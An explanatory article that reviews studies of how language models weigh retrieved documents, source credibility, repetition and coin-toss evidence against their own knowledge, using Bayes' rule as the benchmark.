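A value that a reader should reject can still be useful evidence. Adding a zero by mistake turns 30 mg into 300 mg, but no such slip turns 20 into 300. A reader who thinks typing errors are common should therefore take the page with 300 mg as some support for a true limit of 30. GPT-4o fell back on 20 instead. It did better on a question about a tennis player's doubles partner, which it answered wrongly without a document. When the altered page gave the name "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it correctly answered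 "Sandy Gumulya". It may have worked out the real name from the altered one, or found it elsewhere on the page.

Across the dataset, models followed the page less often the further its value was from their own answer. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed the page 30% less than GPT-4o did. Some of the error sizes are doubtful, though. One example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for skating 10,000 meters, which takes the best skaters more than twelve minutes. GPT-4o accepted an altered time of just over eight minutes, which ClashEval counts as a tenfold error even though it is closer to the true record than 49.45 seconds is.

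### Yielding more when unsure

Bayes' rule also requires a model to follow a document more readily when it is less sure of its own answer, as the Eiffel Tower example showed. Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its answer when it had no document. They could obtain these probabilities for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In every domain, these models followed the document less often when their own answer was more probable. The rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in probability.

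Part of this pattern depended on the prompt. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt invited it to use reasonable judgment than when the prompt demanded strict adherence to the text. Its confidence also made more difference with the first prompt.

These results show that the models responded in the right direction to both the size of the error and their own uncertainty, but not that they moved by the right amount. By the simple rule for obscure films, a reader of pages that are 95% reliable should switch answers whenever its own confidence is below 95%. A reader that switched whenever its confidence was below 99.9% would also produce a downward slope like the one in ClashEval, but it would wrongly defer to the page when its confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. The prompt didn't include the pages' reliability, so the experiment has no correct threshold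 to compare the models against.

The probabilities also did not match how often the models were right. GPT-4o gave its own answers an average probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% of them were right. The gap was larger on recent news, where the average probability was 46.9% and only 8.8% of the answers were right.

However, the probabilities contained information that the models did not use in their answers. Wu and colleagues replaced a model's answer with the one it had given without a document whenever the earlier answer had the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers given with a document tended to have higher probabilities, so the researchers next compared how each answer ranked among those given under the same condition, with or without a document, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. The corrected system kept more of the model's own wrong answers, but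 random swaps that produced the same number of these mistakes gave an accuracy of only 57.5%.

This resembles a failure of reactivity, since a signal about which answer to trust was available but did not determine the choice. The comparison is loose because a probability inside a model is not the same as recognizing a reason.

### Scoring how far a context moves a model

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* introduced two scores that can register a shift in confidence even when the answer stays the same, because they use the model's probabilities for all possible answers. The first is the persuasion score of a context *c* for a question *q*:

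persuasion(*c*, *q*) = sum over all answers *a* of *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × log[*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) ÷ *p*(*a* | *q*)]

Here *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of answer *a* after the model has read context *c*, and *p*(*a* | *q*) is the probability of that answer averaged over all the contexts it might have read. The score is zero when a context makes no difference to the probabilities, and it grows as the context moves them further from the average.

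The second score measures how easily contexts in general can sway the model on a question. It is the average persuasion score, with each context weighted by its probability:

susceptibility(*q*) = sum over all contexts *c* of *p*(*c*) × persuasion(*c*, *q*)

Suppose half the available pages give 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened and half give 1887. A model that becomes certain of whichever year it has just read has a susceptibility of log 2, or about 0.69, while one that ignores the pages has a susceptibility of 0. If a model's confidence in 1889 is 90% after reading a page that gives 1889 and 50% after reading one that gives 1887, its susceptibility is about 0.10.

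The researchers applied the scores to Pythia, a family of fairly small open models, using 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language. They compared real people and places with invented ones that the models could not have read about. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for the real ones in 73 of the 122 kinds of fact for open-ended questions, and in 61 for yes-or-no questions. This pattern fits Bayes' rule, since a model that has often seen a fact in training has more reason to keep its answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Claude and GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern on well-known facts after committing to an answer.

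Putting "Definitely" in front of a statement usually made it more persuasive on yes-or-no questions, although the word adds little or no evidence. The effect rarely appeared on open questions, so it may come from a shallow association between "definitely" and "yes". The researchers looked only at the probabilities for the first token of an answer (a word or piece of a word), which can make it hard to distinguish answers that begin the same way.

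Neither score shows whether a shift was justified, or even which answer it favored. A page that made a model surer of 1889 could score as highly as one that made it doubt that year. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) accounts for direction by measuring how far a context moves the model's probabilities toward a chosen target. In principle, that target could be the posterior given by Bayes' rule, and the score would then test whether the shift was proportionate to the evidence. To calculate that posterior, the experimenter would still need to know how strong the evidence was.

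### What newer models do

ClashEval's percentages describe models from 2024. Newer models have long since overtaken them, so the percentages can't be taken as the error rates of current systems.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested somewhat newer models on questions about news events. Each question had passages supporting the true answer and others supporting a false one. The main prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer the model believed correct. With this prompt, it is harder than in ClashEval to argue that a model was only doing what the user wanted.

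On questions about events before its training data ended, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 33.1% of those it could answer unaided and 76.4% of those it could not. The rates for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, were 21.9% and 53.8%. With true passages, GPT-5.1 answered 92.3% of all the questions correctly and o4-mini 85.8%. Both models therefore accepted much of the correct information and kept most of their own correct answers when the passage was false. The other three models in this part of the test did worse, adopting 63% to 74% of the false answers even on questions they could answer unaided.

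Changing the prompt again had a large effect. One version told the models to check whether the passage was trustworthy but also to base their answer mainly on it. On events from before the end of training, GPT-5.1's overall rate of adopting false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. Becoming more trusting would not by itself have lowered the model's accuracy with true passages.

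Another prompt warned that the passage could be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge when the two conflicted. GPT-5.1 then adopted only 12.9% of the false answers on questions it could answer unaided, and its accuracy with true passages hardly changed. The model could evidently resist more false passages than it did under the main prompt. But this prompt gave a reason for doubt and also told the model which source to prefer, so the improvement may come as much from following that instruction as from better judgment.

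FutureBench did not vary the size of the errors, and nearly all its false passages were fluent accounts of a plausible wrong answer. Two other recent experiments compared more and less plausible falsehoods. Sun and colleagues found that implausible passages misled GPT-5.2 much less than plausible ones, and Luo and colleagues found that five models from 2026 almost always flagged the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Newer models thus still resist implausible falsehoods more than plausible ones. Neither experiment traces how much less often models follow a document as a dose or date in it moves step by step away from the truth, which was ClashEval's particular contribution.

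### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These summaries, which a language model writes from web pages, appear with the search results. Within weeks, one of them advised adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to an 11-year-old post on the discussion site Reddit.

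Like the page that gave 300 mg of olanzapine, the advice to put glue on pizza should start with enormous odds against it for anyone who knows a little about cooking. The evidence for it, a joke post, was also much weaker than a medical reference work. People post jokes like this whether or not glue improves pizza, so the post's likelihood ratio was close to 1, and reading it should have barely changed the odds.

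*Don't Pick a Winner* asserts that the model knew better. It probably did, since advice against eating glue is common, but the paper did not test the model without the Reddit post. The product's design may also explain the error. According to *AI Overviews*, Google's blog post about the errors, the company built the feature to show only information that top search results support. A model following that rule could repeat a claim that it would reject if someone asked whether it was true.

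The rule was especially risky for subjects with little serious material on the web. Google gives the example of the search "How many rocks should I eat?", which hardly anyone had made before. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The company's business may have made the article look more credible, but the claim was still absurd.

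Google responded by limiting the use of satire and user posts, and by showing fewer summaries for nonsensical searches. These changes kept bad evidence away from the model, which can make a product safer without making the model better at judging evidence. Google also pointed out that the errors mostly came from unusual searches and that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often such errors occurred.

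According to Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, The Verge reported in June that a search for how much glue to add to pizza still produced the same recommendation, now citing a Business Insider article about the original blunder. The system treated news coverage of the mistake as support for the advice, though the coverage was no evidence that the advice was good. Chen and colleagues had seen something similar when their system kept giving an answer after they inserted "not" into the sentences that supported it. When reporters at Fortune tried searches about pizza, cheese and glue, they got no summary, possibly because Google had already intervened.

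## Who says it and how often: source credibility and repetition

News stories about Google's advice to put glue on pizza added more pages that mentioned the idea, but they all traced back to one joke. Systems that search the web often encounter this kind of repetition because web pages copy and cite one another. Most experiments so far compare a single document with a model's memory. When documents disagree, a reader has to judge how reliable each source is and whether the sources that agree reached their answer independently.

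### What a second report adds

Suppose a civil registry that is right 90% of the time gives 1987 as Sarah Kim's year of birth, and a social media user who is right 80% of the time gives 1986. If those are the only two possibilities and they start out equally likely, the registry's answer makes the odds 9 to 1 for 1987, and the user's answer, which favors 1986 by 4 to 1, lowers them to 9 to 4.

A second user, as reliable as the first and independent of them, also gives 1986. Together the two posts favor 1986 by 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the registry. But if the second user copied the first, the copy would have appeared whether or not 1986 was right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence.

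| Posts giving 1986 | Combined strength | Probability of 1986, given that the registry says 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one post | 4 to 1 | 31% |
| One user, the same post twice | 4 to 1 | 31% |
| Two users, one copying the other | 4 to 1 | 31% |
| Two independent users | 16 to 1 | 64% |

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells the example and adds an intermediate case, in which two newspapers base their stories on the same wire service report. Reading both provides stronger evidence than reading one twice, perhaps because each paper may have done some checking, but weaker evidence than two separate investigations.

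A reader who sees only the claims can't tell copies from independent reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the content of reports can be right about both. In the example, two posts giving 1986 deserve odds of 16 to 1 if they are independent and 4 to 1 if they are copies, but such a rule must give the same odds in both cases. A fair test of a language model therefore has to include some information about where the reports came from.

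### Invented people and invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran a test of this kind on 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities, including Sarah Kim. For each question, a model saw two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and chose which value was right. The test used 7,440 pairs of tables.

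The models had no memorized facts about the fictional entities, so the experiment tests how they weigh testimony alone, not how they weigh it against their own knowledge. Using fictional entities also makes the starting odds about even. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time.

The sources were invented too, so that no real newspaper's reputation could affect the results. They included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers from fictional towns, social media users with random usernames, and people with ordinary names. Many models tend to favor a table because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. They then compared the probability of an answer with and without the sources:

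source preference = *P*(*A* | tables with sources) − *P*(*A* | tables without sources)

Here *A* is the value in one of the tables. If a model gives 1987 a probability of 50% without sources, and 80% when the registry supports 1987 and a user supports 1986, its preference for the registry is 30 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any leaning toward one of the dates. The researchers averaged this figure over all the pairs.

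Every model preferred a value with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second and individuals last. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not simply choosing the larger number.

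It is sensible to trust a registry more than a stranger about a date of birth, but the experiment can't show whether the models gave the registry the right amount of extra trust, because no source came with a record of accuracy. A single ranking of sources also wouldn't suit every subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

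When the tables had no sources, there was no good reason to choose either value. The researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", and only one model gave it more than half of the probability. The three OLMo models gave it 1% or less. But a model that splits its probability evenly between the two values also expresses uncertainty, even if it doesn't choose "Can't be answered".

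### Counting tables instead of witnesses

Schuster and colleagues next set social media users against a government agency in three ways. They gave two users a table each, named two users above a single table, or showed one user's table twice. They measured how much each arrangement changed the source preference compared with having one source and one table on each side.

| Support for the social media value | Number of users | Number of tables | Average change in source preference |
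|---|---|---|---|
| Two users with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

All 13 models came to prefer the social media value whenever the table appeared twice, even if both copies carried the same username. They still preferred the government's value when two users shared one table.

These results are unreasonable no matter how reliable the sources are. Two users give the same testimony whether they share a table or have one each, but the effect was more than five times as large with separate tables. A second copy from the same user adds no new testimony, yet it moved the models by 30 points. Replacing that copy with a table from a different user, which could be real corroboration, added only about four points. The models seem to have responded mainly to the amount of text on each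 side.

People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. Language models do not always show this effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) had models play users in a simulated social network and did not find it in GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The two results are compatible because rating a statement is a different task from choosing between two conflicting tables.

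Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition. The instruction helped more against repetition than against a real majority, as it should. But it usually did not restore the original ranking, with the largest Llama model the main exception.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training used tables attributed to newspapers and named people. They then tested the model on tables attributed to government agencies and social media users, with a prompt to consider credibility. The effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. In a comparison between government tables and tables with no source, the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original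 preference for the government.

The training examples contained repeated tables but no independent sources that agreed, so they taught the model to discount copies but not how much to trust independent agreement. In the worked example, two independent users should outweigh the registry, and a model that had learned to ignore all agreement would get that case wrong.

### Reports that are partly independent

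In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave 13 newer models a problem in which Bayes' rule determines the exact answer. An unknown value is either 0 or 1, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. They varied how correlated the errors in one source's reports were, from complete independence to exact copying, and stated all the relevant numbers in the prompt. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first.

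This table shows how strongly three agreeing reports from one source support a claim. The weight is the number of independent reports that would be equally strong evidence, and the probabilities assume the claim starts at even odds.

| Correlation between the reports | Correct weight | Correct probability | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
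| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 problems. Haiku treated three exact copies of a report almost as three separate reports. Three separate reports would raise an even chance to about 86%, but three copies should raise it only to 65%. GPT-6 Luna updated too little, most often repeating the starting probability. Reasoning was switched on for the two accurate models and off for Haiku and Luna, which may explain much of the difference.

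Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the first report from each source. Opus and Sol followed this rule, and their answers got worse unless the reports were exact copies, because the rule discarded useful evidence. Haiku's answers got worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Luna had been giving the reports too little weight, and its answers improved slightly when the reports were independent, although it usually didn't give the answer the rule called for. Whether such a rule helps therefore depends on how much the reports overlap and how the model was already weighing them.

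Opus and Sol can do the calculation when the prompt describes how the reports depend on each other. Ordinary documents rarely describe this, so a reader has to notice the connection. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical papers in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. For the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, they started with evidence from a trial called STRIVE, then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report from a separate trial called ARISE.

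When researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two papers came from an independent trial, it answered correctly all ten times on each of three medical topics. In separate sessions, they gave it the initial evidence with the later analysis of the same trial and asked it to assess the claim. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration all five times on each topic. On two further topics, it made this mistake four times out of five, but never after the researchers supplied trial identifiers and told it to combine the evidence by trial.

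GPT-5.5 could recognize the connection but did not use it, which looks like a failure of reactivity. However, it may never have considered whether the papers shared a trial, because only the direct question drew attention to the connection, not the request for an assessment. Marking a paper as independent also doesn't show how much the model's confidence in the claim rose.

### Relevance, tone and position

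Other features of a text can affect a model's answer without making the text better evidence. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study of real web pages, asked models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 contentious questions, including whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each time, the model saw one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

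Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question substantially raised a paragraph's win rate. Adding scientific references or other marks of careful writing made little difference or lowered it. A paragraph must be relevant to count as evidence, but adding such a line doesn't make it more relevant. Ignoring references is easier to defend, because the models couldn't look them up and anyone can add references to a bad argument.

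In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) studied how the wording of a single false claim affects models' answers. They worded each of 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways and tested 18 fairly small open models. For each model, they kept only the facts it got right without the claim, and they excluded two models that got too few right. They then compared how often the models' answers agreed with the claim instead of the memorized fact.

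It makes sense that models followed a claim more often when it cited an authority, and less often when it said that London "might" be the capital of France or that someone's brother believed it. But they were also more likely, without good reason, to follow claims that made an emotional appeal or used the tone an adult uses with a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London").

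Some differences between wordings don't concern belief. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more effective wordings, but it is a request to assume the claim, so "London" could be the right answer. "Remember that London is the capital of France" is also close to an instruction. Du and colleagues ranked the wordings by their average effect across models, so a particular model may respond differently.

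Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how the source of a claim affects a model that already has an answer. In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator reports 137. Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The researchers estimated how much weight, *w*, a model gave to its prior:

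log(final odds) = *w* × log(prior odds) + strength of the new evidence

A model that follows Bayes' rule has a *w* of 1. In nine models doing arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. With a *w* of 0.4, a model that began with odds of 99 to 1 for 127 over 137 would answer as if those odds had been about 6 to 1. The weight was lower when the number came from a tool than when a user stated it. A calculator may well deserve more trust than a user, but the model should account for that by treating the calculator's output as stronger evidence, not by discounting what it already knew.

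The order of documents can also matter. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to summarize sets of differing documents. They estimated each document's contribution to a summary by measuring how much the document raised the probability that a separate small model assigned to that summary. The first document contributed most for all seven models.

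In Llama 3.1 8B, the first document contributed more than an equal share: 69.0% rather than roughly 34% when the documents described different things with the same name, 38.4% rather than roughly 19% when they differed in level of detail, and 35.0% rather than roughly 22% when they took opposing views. The task was to represent all the documents fairly, though favoring an early document can be reasonable in other settings because search engines put the most relevant results first. Xie and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in a Llama 2 model, which kept its remembered answer more often when the passage supporting that answer came last.

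The preference for early documents also seems to cause wrong answers. Yang and colleagues shifted Llama's internal activity toward the average of its activity when given each document alone. The model's accuracy on questions about facts that change over time rose from 19.5% to 38.7%.

### Confidence after conflicting evidence

A model's choice between documents doesn't show how confident it is. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with various kinds of evidence and recorded their confidence. These are the results for science questions, with confidence stated in words or numbers.

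| Evidence supplied | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: correct | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct passage | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct passage with contradicting sentences added | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting passage | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage about something else | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

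Conflicting passages had little effect on confidence. The study measured confidence in three ways, and the only statistically significant change was a fall in GPT-4o's stated confidence. Bayesian reasoning requires lowering confidence in a claim in response to evidence against it, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the models do not reliably do this.

The figures don't establish that, because they give the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave after reading the passage. A model might give one answer with 85% confidence, read a conflicting passage, and then give a different answer with 83% confidence. Its recorded confidence would have fallen by only two points even though it had changed its answer. A proper test would track the probability of the original answer.

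Adding contradicting sentences to a correct passage is a better test. Accuracy barely changed, so the models probably kept most of their answers, but the added sentences should have lowered their confidence. GPT-3.5's confidence did not fall, and GPT-4o's fell by less than one point. Some of the added sentences may have been irrelevant to the answer, which would partly explain this.

The irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by almost 14 points, far more than the conflicting passages did, though they should not have changed it. Passages from an entirely different field lowered it less, so the model may have mistaken the other irrelevant passages for relevant evidence.

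Kim and colleagues also gave the models stronger and weaker evidence for the correct answer, for example by attributing it to an authoritative source or to an anonymous post. The models generally stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger. The probabilities they gave to the words of their answers did not follow this pattern, so whether a model appears to respond to a source's credibility can depend on how researchers measure its confidence.

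## How much evidence stands behind an answer: the coin-toss experiments

Two people who give the same probability should sometimes respond differently to the same new evidence. Suppose both think a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but one has seen it land heads once in two tosses and the other has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. If the next toss lands heads, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

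Those figures come from a simple rule:

probability of heads on the next toss = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Here *n* is the number of tosses so far, and *k* is the number that landed heads. Bayes' rule gives this result for someone who starts out thinking that every rate of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as adding two imaginary tosses, one heads and one tails.

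In the Eiffel Tower example, a model's starting confidence and the page's reliability were enough to determine the update, because there were only two possible years. A coin can have any rate of heads, so a 50% chance of heads is an average over many possible rates. A rate of 20% or 80% is very unlikely after 20 heads in 40 tosses but still plausible after one head in two, so one more toss can shift the average further after two tosses than after 40.

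A belief about a coin therefore has a content, which is the prediction it gives now, and a weight, which is the number of new tosses that would count as much as that prediction. To measure the weight, an experimenter has to supply more tosses and see how much the prediction changes.

### Earlier tests with coins

Coins suit this research because the correct answer is known exactly, which is rarely true of documents about real events. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the probabilities that small open models gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Before seeing any tosses, every model favored heads. Models not trained to follow instructions kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated the coin's rate of heads. Listing tosses in the prompt worked much better, and as few as three brought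 the predictions noticeably closer to the true rate.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models update broadly as Bayes' rule requires and that most errors come from poor starting points. But the formula that best fitted the predictions gives less weight to older tosses. It keeps a running count of heads and another of tails, and multiplies both by a number γ before adding each new toss:

new count of heads = γ × old count of heads + 1 if the toss landed heads

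If γ is 1, every toss counts equally, but the best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. At 0.91, the counts of heads and tails together level off at about 11 tosses, however long the record is. At 0.31, they level off at about 1.4. Discounting old tosses throws away good evidence if the coin stays the same, but it is sensible if the coin may have changed. In this test, the coin's rate of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through.

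Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models' predictions change when there is no new evidence. They showed models 50 tosses and had them continue the sequence. Tosses that a model makes up are not evidence about the coin, so on average they should leave its prediction unchanged. Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more frequent over 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues also pointed out that we can't tell from a single prediction how uncertain a model is about the coin's rate.

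*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 tosses, one per turn of a conversation. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but often smaller models stayed too close to 50% and larger ones moved too close to 0% or 100%. These three studies show errors in how models learn from a sequence of tosses. They don't test whether predictions stay the same when the same evidence is presented in different forms, as they should if a model weighs evidence correctly.

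### Measuring weight in tosses

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They told each model that a coin had an unknown but fixed chance of landing heads, then gave it one of four kinds of information.

| What the model read | Example | Weight it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 64 tosses written out in order | 64 tosses |
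| Summary | 32 heads and 32 tails in 64 tosses | 64 tosses |
| Reported rate | A source puts the chance of heads at 50% | Depends on the source's reliability |
| Instruction | Assume that the chance of heads is 50% | No number of tosses should change it |

They then added new tosses, usually sixteen, of which either four or twelve landed heads. They asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or what the probability of heads was on the next toss. Both questions have the same correct answer, apart from the units.

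Across many such cases, they fitted this equation to a model's estimates:

estimate after the new tosses = *c* + *a* × *π* + *S* × *κ*

The proportion of heads in the original information is *π* (the Greek letter pi, here just a label), and the proportion in the new tosses is *κ*. The slope *a* measures how much the original information still affects the estimate, and *S* measures how much the new tosses affect it. The constant *c* captures whatever depends on neither. The weight of the original belief is then:

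*w* = *m* × *a* ÷ *S*

where *m* is the number of new tosses. This *w* is a number of tosses, unlike the *w* in Kawada and Kellis's equation, which multiplied the prior odds. For a reader who follows Bayes' rule after a record of 64 tosses and sixteen new ones, *a* is 64/82, or about 0.78, and *S* is 16/82, or about 0.20. The weight is therefore 64, as it should be. Dividing one slope by the other also cancels out any general habit of giving answers too close to 50%, because that habit shrinks both slopes equally.

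Suppose a model has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses, and four of the next sixteen land heads. It has now seen 36 heads in 80 tosses, so its estimate should fall from 0.50 to about 0.45. If its original belief were worth only nine tosses, the estimate would fall to about 0.34:

(9 × 0.50 + 16 × 0.25) ÷ (9 + 16) = 0.34

That model would defer too much to the new tosses. If its belief carried as much weight as 151 tosses, its estimate would fall only to about 0.48, and it would be resisting them too much.

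### The same tosses in different forms

Both of those extremes occurred. Across the nine models, 64 tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The table gives the weights for the five models with the most parameters, apart from one whose answers to the first question were often unreadable.

| Model | Record, asked about the next 100 tosses | Summary, asked about the next 100 | Record, asked about the next toss | Summary, asked about the next toss |
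|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The number at the end of each model's name is its parameter count in billions. Larger models came no closer to the correct weight. The weights were wrong by an average factor of 2.1 in the six smaller models and 2.5 in the three largest. When asked about the next toss, the largest models gave records and summaries similar weights, but those weights were at most half the correct size.

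When asked about the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-32B changed its answer too much after a record and too little after a summary of equally strong evidence. A single tendency to trust or distrust new evidence therefore cannot explain these results.

Some of these weights are averages over very different answers. When Qwen3-235B was given a summary and asked about the next hundred tosses, 74% of its answers repeated the summary's proportion without adjusting for the new tosses. A weight of 100 therefore doesn't mean that the model consistently gave the summary as much weight as 100 tosses.

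Li and colleagues also made a more direct comparison, without the equation, in the six models they ran on their own computers. They selected records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. They measured the gap between the estimate when twelve of the new tosses were heads and the estimate when four were. By Bayes' rule the gap should be about 0.10, and Qwen3-32B came close with both records and summaries. In Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 0.11 after a record and 0.04 after a summary. In the other four models, estimates moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record.

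The layout of the new tosses also mattered. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the new tosses affected the probability that a model gave to heads as the next item in the sequence. After a record of 64 tosses, the slope *S* should be about 0.20. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.36 when the new tosses were on their own line and zero when they continued the line of the original record.

A model's next-word probability can also disagree with the estimate it states. In Llama, the probability followed a long record closely and almost ignored a reported rate, while the stated estimate did the reverse. This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues, who looked only at next-word probabilities, found that listed tosses had much more effect than a reported rate. In some models, a reported rate barely changes those probabilities.

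### Reports and instructions

A reported rate isn't equivalent to a fixed number of tosses, because new tosses are also evidence about whether the source is right. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports a 25% chance of heads, and that its figure tells us nothing when it is wrong. If four of the next sixteen tosses land heads, the probability that the source is right rises to about 99%. If twelve land heads, it falls to about 1%, and the estimated chance of heads should rise to about 72%, nearly the same as if there had been no report.

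Li and colleagues described some sources as accurate 95% of the time and others 55% of the time. A careful reader would trust the less reliable source less from the start and abandon its figure more readily when the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models run locally, only Qwen3-32B did both when asked about the next hundred tosses.

The weight the models gave a report also depended heavily on the question. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Llama stuck to the reported rate whatever the new tosses were. When asked about the next toss, it treated the report as worth 54 tosses. Qwen3-8B's weight for a report fell from 288 tosses to 10 with the same change of question.

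A model told to assume a rate should keep it, because the instruction isn't evidence for it. None of the six models revised the rate when asked about the next hundred tosses, but four did when asked about the next toss. The prompts made explicit whether the rate was a report or an instruction, which earlier experiments on documents often left unclear, but the models did not consistently act on the difference.

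### Neglect of sample size in people

People also have trouble taking the amount of evidence into account. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky studied this in a 1992 paper that distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. The strength of a letter of recommendation is how warmly it praises the candidate, and its weight depends on how credible the writer is. For a sample, strength is the proportion observed and weight is the sample size.

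Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarized experiments in which people were too confident when a small sample had an extreme proportion, and not confident enough when a large sample had a moderate one. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Four heads in five tosses and 14 heads in 25 both favor the higher rate by about 3.4 to 1, because each has three more heads than tails. Someone who looks mainly at the proportion will find 80% heads far more convincing than 56%. A similar mistake could lead a reader to overreact to a striking scientific result.

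The three smallest models in Li and colleagues' study were similarly insensitive to the number of tosses. When the number stated in a summary rose from 8 to 64, the summary's weight should have grown eightfold, but it grew at most 3.5 times and sometimes shrank. For Qwen3.8-27B, the weight grew too much, by about fifteen times. The comparison with people is loose because Griffin and Tversky measured how confident people were after seeing a sample, while Li and colleagues measured how far estimates moved when more evidence arrived.

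### Writing out the counts

The open models answered immediately in the tests described so far. When three of them reasoned in writing first, records and summaries of 64 tosses were both worth 58 to 67 tosses. These three models typically wrote down the number of heads in the original evidence, added the heads in the new tosses and calculated the answer from the total.

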